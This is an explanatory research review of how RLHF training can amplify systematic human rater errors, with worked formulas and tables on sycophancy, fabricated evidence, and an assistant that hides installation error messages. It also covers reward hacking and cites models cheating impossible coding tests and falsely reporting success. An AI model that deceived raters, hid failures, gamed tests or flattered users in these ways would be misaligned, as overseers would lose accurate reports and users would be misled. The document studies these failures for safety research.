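# Predicting which human cognitive weaknesses reinforcement learning will discover and exploit

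## How training on human approval can find human errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but can't write down what makes it good, as with a helpful answer, a fair summary or a robot's backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of the method, using video games and simulated robots. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to finish training large language models before release, including GPT-4 and Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Developers now also train models on the judgements of other AI models and on automatic checks, such as tests that run a piece of code.

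People who judge a model's outputs make mistakes, and some of these mistakes are consistently in the same direction. Training that rewards their approval can therefore push the model toward outputs that trigger those mistakes. Whether anyone can predict which mistakes these will be depends on how the training works and on what counts as a human error.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. Training starts from the reference policy, a model that already writes fluent text.

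Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Its raters (the people whose judgements train the model) picked the best of four continuations or summaries of the same passage. Both groups preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people gave them more consistently. Even so, on four-way choices Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with their hired raters 38% to 46% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

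Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score r. They adjust it until differences in score predict the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training uses the reward model in place of human judges because people are slow. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to backflip took about 900 human judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

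In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs score higher, less a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

R(output) = r(output) − β · log(π(output) / ρ(output))

Here π is the probability the policy gives the output, ρ is the probability the reference policy gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β. The average of the log term over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of optimization pressure, which is how far training has moved the policy in pursuit of reward. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a reward model learns from ordinary outputs, so its scores mean little for strange ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian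 and colleagues, 2026) still gives the objective in the same form. The objective's exact solution is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score, and much of the theory of amplified errors is based on this solution.

### True quality, the rater's judgement and the training signal

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question had two possible answers, and the model argued for the one it chose. At an ordinary reading speed, a rater could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in that time. The raters accepted more wrong answers after the model had gone through RLHF than before.

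Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is true quality, or whether the answer is correct, which several people determined by reading the passage without a time limit. The second is the rater's judgement after three minutes. The third is the training signal, which is the score from a reward model that imitates many such judgements.

Suppose the model picks the wrong answer and supports it with a crisp argument and a real but irrelevant quotation from the passage. The answer's true quality is zero, but the rater has not reached the paragraph that settles the question, and she accepts it. The reward model was fitted to the judgments of many raters who accepted crisp arguments with quotations, so it gives the answer a high score, and the algorithm makes such answers more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The result is an exploit, a learned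 behaviour that gains reward through an error in the feedback rather than by doing the task better. It raises the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

The algorithm has access to only one of the three, the training signal. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) therefore treats reward models as optimization targets, not as accurate representations of human values.

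The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assumes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if it is not immediately apparent. That assumption is safe enough for questions about a passage, but it may not hold for value judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without having a settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If there was no stable preference, it is hard to say what would count as an error about it. Forecasts of human error are therefore easiest to test on tasks with checkable answers.

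### Three causes of an exploit

A bad output can score well because of a rater weakness, which is a systematic error in human judgement. It can also score well because the reward model has a flaw that no rater shares, or because the rater lacked information she needed. Of these causes, only a rater weakness is cognitive, and it is the only one we can expect psychology to predict.

Christiano and colleagues found a failure in the video game Pong that came from the reward model rather than from the raters' judgment. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless identical volleys. No rater had approved of such volleys, but the reward model had captured only part of what the raters wanted. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented the problem.

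In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained the policy against the smaller models. As optimization pressure grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The labels contained no human error, so a curve of this shape is not evidence of human error.

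More data helps against such flaws, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 units. More data doesn't help against a weakness that raters share, because their additional labels only teach the reward model the same error more exactly.

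In the standard example of raters lacking information, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image and could not judge depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene as depth cues, without changing the raters.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how, in general, training on human approval can go wrong even when the rater has no cognitive bias. The paper models a rater who is rational apart from random noise but sees only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages, and a user who assumes that no errors means success rewards it for hiding them. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then favours the policy whose results look best to the rater. If that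 policy is worse than the truly best one, it makes the rater overestimate its results, sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

Cases of rater weakness are harder to isolate. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained policy copied 71% of its sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the articles. This preference may not reflect a rater weakness, since the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. But that does not explain why raters preferred copies to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick substitute for checking accuracy, which would be a rater weakness, but could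 not rule out that the instructions caused much of the preference.

The rater with three minutes is also a borderline case. She had the whole passage but read only a fifth of it, and Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can amount to partial observability. A workable test compares her with an ideal judge who has read the same fifth. If that judge would also accept the answer, the rater lacked information. If the judge would remain unsure, and the rater accepted the answer because the argument sounded confident, her judgment was at fault.

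Published classifications seldom make these distinctions. Researchers use "reward hacking" as the general term for exploits and usually sort cases by the part of the system that fails. Wang and colleagues put long-windedness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) in a class of surface features that raise the score. They put learned reward models, AI judges and automatic checkers in another class, but have none for human raters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has two categories, flawed reward signals and loosely constrained environments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has four mechanisms, none of them specific to human judgement. These schemes suit engineers who have to repair a system, but they omit the distinction that matters for forecasting. A reader who learns only that a model became long-winded can't tell whether raters like long answers, the reward model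 merely overrates them, or nobody had time to check the additional claims.

### Biases and choice models

A cognitive bias is a departure from logic or evidence in a predictable direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists and behavioural economists have named and documented many such departures, which together make up the bias catalogue.

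Careless errors average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and scatter around a stable preference, but a bias remains because it persistently shifts preferences in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about a bias they suspect but have not measured, a drift in raters' preferences under stressful working conditions. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, even a thousand labels will train the reward model toward that 60% preference, which by the formula above puts the wrong answer 0.4 points ahead.

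The usual allowance for noise does not correct this either. Developers can adjust the formula for unreliable raters, which moves the predicted preferences toward 50%, but the better output is still always predicted to be the more likely choice. Horter and colleagues tested the consequences with a set of questions designed to trigger biases. They made the biased answer the preferred one in three labels out of four and trained a language model on the result. Its rate of right answers fell from 42.4% to 1.8%. The model ended up far more biased than its data because reinforcement learning maximises the score and does not reproduce the raters' proportions. Horter and colleagues constructed the labels themselves, so their experiment is evidence that training amplifies a majority error, but it does not show which errors real raters would make.

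The bias catalogue gives directions. A choice model gives numbers: it predicts a person's next choice from what that person has seen and been rewarded for. The simplest kind has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. After each outcome, the value V of the chosen option moves part of the way toward the reward just received:

new V = old V + α · (reward − old V)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Choice then follows value, with noise:

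P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (V(A) − V(B))))

where s measures how strictly the person follows the values. Suppose the rater can either accept an answer unchecked or check it against the passage. Let checking have a fixed value of 0.6, accepting a starting value of 0.5, α be 0.2 and s be 5. At first she accepts unchecked 38% of the time. If she does so five times and learns each time that the answer was right (a reward of 1), the value of accepting climbs to 0.84 and she now accepts unchecked 77% of the time. One bad surprise (a reward of 0) brings her down to 59%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is not peculiar to them. Recent outcomes weigh more than old ones, so the order in which good and bad answers arrive changes how closely she looks at the next one.

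The choice rule has the same form as the reward model's formula, which Christiano and colleagues present as a case of the Luce–Shepard rule from mathematical psychology. They also added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. RLHF thus already contains a model of how people choose. In that model, the rater makes random errors but has no biases and does not learn from one comparison to the next.

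### Four levels of forecast

Forecasting that "the false positive rate will rise by 20 points" takes much more evidence than forecasting that "training will exploit human error." The table lists four levels of specificity, each with an invented forecast for the rater who has three minutes.

| Level | What the forecast specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That some exploit will appear | The reward model's score will keep rising after accuracy has stopped |
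| 2 | Which family it belongs to | The policy will gain approval through persuasive presentation |
| 3 | Which specific behaviour | Wrong answers will come with genuine but irrelevant quotations |
| 4 | How strong it will be | The false positive rate will rise by 20 percentage points at a KL divergence of 10 |

These levels are the standard for judging every source of prediction, from formal theory to records of deployed systems. Anyone who accepts that raters and reward models are imperfect can make a level 1 forecast, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019 when they warned that their training gave models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. A level 2 forecast shows a developer where to look, a level 3 forecast lets them write a test before training starts, and a level 4 forecast lets them decide how far to let the training run.

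A source can reach level 4 without reaching the intermediate levels. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score on runs that picked the best of up to 1,000 outputs, then correctly predicted how the score would behave with up to 60,000. They predicted how much optimization would help or hurt, but not what the policy's outputs would look like. Psychology tends to have the opposite problem, because the catalogue of biases is so long that almost any exploit will match some entry once it is known. Finding a match afterwards doesn't count as a forecast at any level.

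## What theory says about which errors get amplified

The objective of RLHF, a score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, has an exact solution:

π(output) = ρ(output) · exp(r(output) / β) / Z

Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability ρ times a factor that grows exponentially with its score r. The constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. A smaller β weakens the penalty and increases the optimization pressure.

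The formula explains how a slight preference among raters can become a near-certain choice by the policy. When a reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds. Training then multiplies the policy's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. In the earlier example, raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. If the policy starts out giving both answers equally often, training at β = 0.1 makes it give the wrong one 98% of the time, because 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. The same arithmetic fits the near-total loss of right answers that Horter and colleagues produced with labels biased three to one.

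### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief. The reference policy gives a plain, correct answer 70% of the time (reward 0), agrees with the user 25% of the time (reward 0.5) and fabricates evidence for the belief 5% of the time (reward 2). These rewards mean that raters prefer agreement to the correct answer 62% of the time, and fabricated evidence to the correct answer 88% of the time.

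The table gives the shares after training at two values of β and after best-of-N selection, where the developer draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Setting | Plain and correct | Agreement | Fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Trained at β = 1 | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| Trained at β = 0.5 | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Best of 4 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
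| Best of 32 | 0% | 19% | 81% |

As β falls, agreement peaks at 28% near β = 1.3 and then declines, although raters like it exactly as much as before. It is still the more common fault at β = 1, but fabricated evidence overtakes it once β drops below about 0.93. These changes happen early in training. At β = 0.5 the KL divergence is only about 1.4, compared with about 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 outputs, as Gao and colleagues did.

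Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so the two-point reward for fabrication has no more effect than a reward of 0.6 would. As N grows, agreement therefore climbs to about 60% of answers before fabrication displaces it. With the same raters and reference policy, a developer who tested the best of 4 would report sycophancy, and one who tested the best of 32 would report fabrication.

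A forecast based only on a survey of the raters would have identified fabricated evidence as the main danger, while one based only on how often the reference policy showed each behaviour would have identified agreement. Each forecast would have been right at some levels of optimisation pressure and wrong at others, because the weakness that training exploits first may not be the one it eventually exploits most. Forecasting therefore requires knowing the raters' error, the behaviour's starting frequency and the optimisation pressure.

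The exact solution also overstates what training can find. With a reward lead of 2 and β = 0.1, it multiplies an output's odds by nearly 500 million, so an exploit that began at one in a million would end up as almost all of the model's output. A real algorithm can only reinforce outputs it has sampled, and a run that samples 100,000 outputs would probably never produce this exploit.

### The covariance condition

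Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule behind such numbers. As pressure (1/β) rises from zero, a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the reference policy. For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, the covariance is easy to compute:

growth rate = share of the behaviour × (its mean reward − the mean reward of all outputs)

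In the example, the mean reward of all outputs is 0.225. The growth rate is 0.069 for agreement, 0.089 for fabricated evidence and −0.158 for plain answers, so fabrication gains share faster than agreement from the start, even while it is rarer. If fabrication had started at 2% and plain answers at 73%, agreement would have gained share faster at first. By the time β had fallen to 2, agreement would have gained four percentage points and fabrication three. But at β = 0.5, fabrication would have made up 44% of outputs and agreement 27%.

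The same rule holds later in training, with the current policy's averages in place of the reference policy's. A behaviour becomes more common only while it scores above the current average. In the example, agreement stops becoming more common when the average reward passes 0.5.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues compare answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. Under weak optimization pressure, agreement grows if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for the one in twenty worded well enough to score 3. Agreement then rises to 58% under weaker pressure (β = 1) but falls to 26% under stronger pressure (β =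 0.5), so a short trial run would have wrongly predicted an increase.

They also show that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic. Developers can use this forecast by looking at questions on which the reference policy agrees only some of the time. The forecast is safest under light optimization pressure, since fabricated evidence in the example started at only 5% and still took over.

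Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean reward to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreement has the higher mean reward precisely when this average is positive. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth, an absurd one, loses 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement.

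Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap occurs, using factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

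This correctly predicted the direction in which a specific behaviour would change, before any optimization. But the prediction came from reward-model scores rather than knowledge of raters, and someone first had to choose agreement as the behaviour to measure. Covariance can rank behaviours that have already been proposed, but it can't identify new ones.

Shapira and colleagues make one untested forecast about people. They conjecture that policies become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will reward agreement with it.

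The proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop it from growing. In the worked example at β = 1, a penalty of about 0.15 holds agreement at 25%, while fabricated evidence rises from 25% to 26%. Correcting for one predicted exploit doesn't reduce the others and may slightly increase them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model a rational rater who sees only part of the assistant's work. The error that gets amplified is her wrong belief about what the assistant did. In what they call deceptive inflation, the policy gains approval by making the rater overestimate it more than she would overestimate the truly best policy. In what they call overjustification, the policy gives up real value to make the rater underestimate it less than she would underestimate the best policy.

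The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Moving from the best policy to one that is worse but looks better widens this gap, so average overestimation must rise, average underestimation must fall, or both.

Suppose the assistant that installs software and can hide error messages fails in half of its attempts. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with a hidden message −6, because the user goes on to build on broken software. An attempt is then worth 1 on average if the assistant shows errors, and 0 if it hides them, the same as not trying.

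The rater sees an empty log both when the assistant hides a failure and when it never tries. If she thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of meaning a hidden failure, she scores it at −1.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.25, and RLHF favors it over trying openly. RLHF would favor trying openly only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user and leaves an empty log by default. The assistant can print a long log instead, but this wastes the user's attention and reduces the value by 2. A rater who gives the empty log only an even chance of success values it at 3 and the long log at 4. The policy therefore learns to print long logs, although the user would be better off with a successful installation and an empty log.

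A forecaster who knew what raters infer from silence could therefore say which failure to expect. Lang and colleagues tested versions of both examples with a simulated rater. The policy began or stopped hiding errors exactly where they had calculated, and the calculation for long logs failed in only four settings. The environments were tiny and the experimenters set the rater's beliefs, so the result shows that the theory works when its inputs are right. Nobody has measured those beliefs in real raters reading real logs.

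The rater in this theory also never learns. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would make no error on average, because she would know how often an empty log conceals a failure. Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes. With a choice model that described how they update after discovering concealed failures, researchers could predict how long the exploit would keep earning reward.

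### Raters who misjudge the agent

Raters may see everything that happened and still be wrong about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it, and a policy trained on her choice may drive off the edge.

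The damage has a proven limit in a simplified setting with noiseless preferences. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.99, the loss could be 100 times the misjudgement.

In their simulations, an agent crossed a grid with deadly cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. Labels based on the wrong rate often lowered its return only modestly. When half its moves were random, the average return was −8.45 with labels based on a flawless agent and −7.36 with labels based on the right rate. The reverse mistake did more harm, since a flawless agent's return fell from 7.92 to 3.47 when the labels were based on half its moves being random. At 10% random moves, however, labels based on a flawless agent did better than labels based on the right rate.

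Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about an agent change people's ratings. Participants, in three groups of 46, first watched a video of the car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. They then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. People who saw the crash video chose caution more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video. The analysis also excluded many participants for failing quality checks and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

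The size of the effect is uncertain, but its kind matters for forecasting. What people saw beforehand changed how they rated clips that all showed legal driving, and the standard RLHF model of a rater does not account for this influence.

### Why ratings alone can't separate values from errors

All of these results take the rater's error as given, but identifying that error is harder than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from complete knowledge of a person's behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns her wants into actions. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that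 reward function.

A rater who keeps accepting confident wrong answers may want accuracy and be misled by confidence. She may instead like confident prose, in which case she has made no error. She may even want to avoid confident wrong answers and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more of her ratings would not show which is correct.

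Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific response to this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. One of the simplest accounts describes a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what she does, and another describes a person who wants nothing and acts anyway. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed.

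They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible account is more complex than these because it has to include many facts about bias. In one anchoring experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted must include how much the digits distorted each price.

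Telling errors from preferences requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation. Wen and colleagues made one when they treated the answer people reach with unlimited reading time as correct. Hardly anyone would object to that for a question about a passage, but when people judge which of two essays is better, the slower verdict might reflect a different mood or standard, so treating it as their true preference is a normative choice.

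The tilting formula predicts which behaviors training will amplify from raters' scores alone, so its prediction is the same whether raters like confident prose or are misled by it. A developer could have predicted from ratings alone that Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer would copy whole sentences, but could not have learned from them whether copying exploited a weakness. The distinction matters in practice when conditions change, because giving raters more reading time should remove an error but not a preference.

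### When the assumed model of the rater is wrong

One response is to model the rater more accurately and correct for her errors. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. If she praises a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, and the developer knows she was fooled, her praise is evidence that she values grasping. They represent her belief as a list of features, each with a strength. If her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur, her feedback is enough to determine what she values. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains however much feedback she gives.

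Lang and colleagues had already found that ambiguity in their software example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so nobody can tell from the ratings whether the user minds the setting. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three of four small tests, while ordinary training never found it. The one failure was due to ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of the successes to luck.

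These tests used a correct model of the rater, but real models will be somewhat wrong. Theoretical results on how much this matters are mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions that Hong et al. consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. The bad cases are adversarial, but this is little reassurance because reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score too well.

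The usual assumption that a rater is rational apart from random noise can do more harm than the irrationality it ignores. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds in simulations that this assumption, when wrong, hurt inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. An observer who assumes she is rational apart from noise concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

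*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a system that infers what a person wants from her choices is wrong about which options she had. In the worst case, she chose what she would actually like least among the options the system thinks she had. The system assumes sheQ chose the best one, so it infers the opposite of what she wants. Other mistakes about her options do much less harm, so a developer who must guess at them can favor the less harmful mistakes.

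Better models of raters also require better records. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the raters and usually lack any history of what each rater had already seen. Without that history, researchers can't estimate raters' learning rates or check whether an early run of good answers made them careless.

### Do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

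In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems do safety research, training them on human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument covers tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and it doesn't require the system to intend to deceive. They don't measure the effect, but the tilting formula can be used to test their logic.

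Suppose reviewers approve all correct outputs, 10% of outputs with an obvious error, and 70% of outputs with a subtle error. Let the reward be the approval rate. The table shows the effect of training at β = 0.25 on an easy task, which the reference policy usually gets right, and on a hard task, which it usually gets wrong.

| Task | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Outputs with an error that pass review |
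|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Easy, after training | 96% | under 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, before training | 10% | 45% | 45% | 36% |
| Hard, after training | 40% | 5% | 55% | 39% |

In both cases, the errors become concentrated in the subtle kind, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% before training to 35% afterwards. Concentration describes only the mix of errors, so the number that get through can still rise or fall. That number falls on the easy task and rises slightly on the hard one, where a 70% approval rate is well above average and the covariance condition therefore favours subtle errors.

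More pressure doesn't necessarily make this worse. At β = 0.1 the policy gets the hard task right 82% of the time, because correct work still has the highest score. It keeps getting worse with more pressure only if some errors score higher than correct work, for example when an invented result is cleaner than a real one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks where human judgement is flawed enough to make that plausible. The argument also depends on reviewers missing some kinds of error more often than others. If they missed every kind equally often, training would not favour one kind over another.

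The examples that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current systems show that errors are frequent, but not that they are concentrated. In the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. This fits poorly with a simple version of the argument, but an impossible task has no correct output for the policy to move toward, and automatic tests may have shaped these habits more than human reviewers did.

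They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike any a person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may miss these because they have never had to look for them. A list of known human biases would be a poor guide to such errors, and measured catch rates would be better. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. A forecaster would need the catch rates from such an exercise, sorted by type of error, to replace the invented 10% and 70% in this calculation.

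## Bias catalogues from behavioural economics as a source of forecasts

An entry in the bias catalogue gives the direction of an error and the setting in which psychologists observed it. For example, an entry might record that people pull their estimates toward a number they have just seen. The tilting formula requires the size of the raters' error and the behaviour's starting frequency, and the catalogue contains neither.

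Even a well-measured entry has this limit. *Psychology and Economics* (DellaVigna, 2007) describes a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler in which the median participant was indifferent between $15 now and $20 in a month, and also between $15 now and $100 in ten years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 345% over the month and 19% over the ten years, so people discount the near future far more steeply than the distant one. The entry therefore gives both the direction and the size of the bias for hypothetical sums of money. But it doesn't show how strongly a rater would favour an answer that pleases the user today over one that serves the user better next month, or whether this tendency would sway her more than a confident tone would. A developer therefore can't make a level 4 forecast, which requires a size, and has no ranking to help decide which of many level 3 forecasts to test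 first.

### From biases to predicted exploits

The table lists eleven catalogued biases that are relevant to rating. For each, it gives the behaviour that training should favour if raters have the bias and the competing outputs are otherwise equally good.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Predicted exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | Find easily read statements truer | Polished, simply worded prose around a wrong answer |
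| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | Agreement with a belief the prompt reveals, with only the evidence for it |
| Authority | Defer to apparent expertise | Named institutions, technical terms and citations, real or invented |
| Confidence cues | Take a confident speaker to be accurate | Fewer hedges, and exact figures where the evidence supports only a range |
| Anchoring | Pull estimates toward a number already seen | A convenient early figure that makes a wrong estimate look plausible |
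| Framing | Judge the same fact differently when its wording changes | "Passes nine of ten tests" in place of "fails one test" |
| Order | Give early information more weight | Sound material first, doubtful steps near the end |
| Decoys | Prefer an option that sits beside a similar but worse one | A weak alternative next to the recommended one |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | Warnings about what the user would lose by ignoring the advice |
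| Reciprocity | Return favours | Compliments, unrequested extras and displays of effort |
| Neglect of omissions | Overlook what is missing | Silence about the failed case or the awkward exception |

A policy can only exploit a bias whose trigger it controls, so some of these biases are better candidates than others. The policy doesn't choose which of two outputs a rater sees first or what the other output looks like. If developers randomise the positions, a preference for the first output cancels out of the labels. The policy can therefore exploit order and decoy effects only within a single answer, where psychologists don't usually measure them. It can freely vary how fluent and confident its text sounds and what the text omits.

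Some biases in the table also predict opposite behaviour. Fluency predicts short, simple answers, while reciprocity predicts long ones with extras. Loss aversion predicts alarming answers, and confirmation bias predicts reassuring ones. Because the table would fit either outcome, a match found after training is weak evidence that it can forecast what a model will learn.

The entries also cannot all be strong at once. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the piranha theorem, which holds that many large effects on the same behaviour would interfere with one another and leave mostly small ones. A simple version applies to the table. If the eleven biases acted independently on the same set of ratings, the shares of variation they explained could not add up to more than 100%, so if they were equally strong, none could correlate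 with the ratings at more than 0.30. Real differences in quality and chance also explain some of the variation, so most entries must be weak on any given task, and the catalogue doesn't show which.

The table can suggest experiments. For example, a developer can add an irrelevant quotation to a wrong answer, change nothing else, and count how many more raters accept it. The increase is the missing effect size for that task and those raters.

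### Heuristics that work until training exploits them

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many of the listed biases are not errors. In the Linda problem, people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and far fewer answer incorrectly when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Framing effects can also be reasonable. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting at a recommendation, which is useful information for the patient. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer accuses the field of seeing systematic bias where there is only random error or no error.

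Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that judgements of frequency show large systematic biases too, so rewording the question doesn't eliminate them. The dispute is partly about what counts as rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't settle that kind of normative assumption.

Much of the dispute matters less for forecasting exploits than it seems to. Suppose the reference policy sounds confident in half its answers, and that 80% of those are right, compared with 50% of the rest. A rater who can't check the answers is right to prefer the confident ones. Training on her choices makes every answer sound confident without making the answers more accurate, so only 65% of confident answers are now right. If she still expects 80% of them to be right, she is making a systematic error that she didn't make before training.

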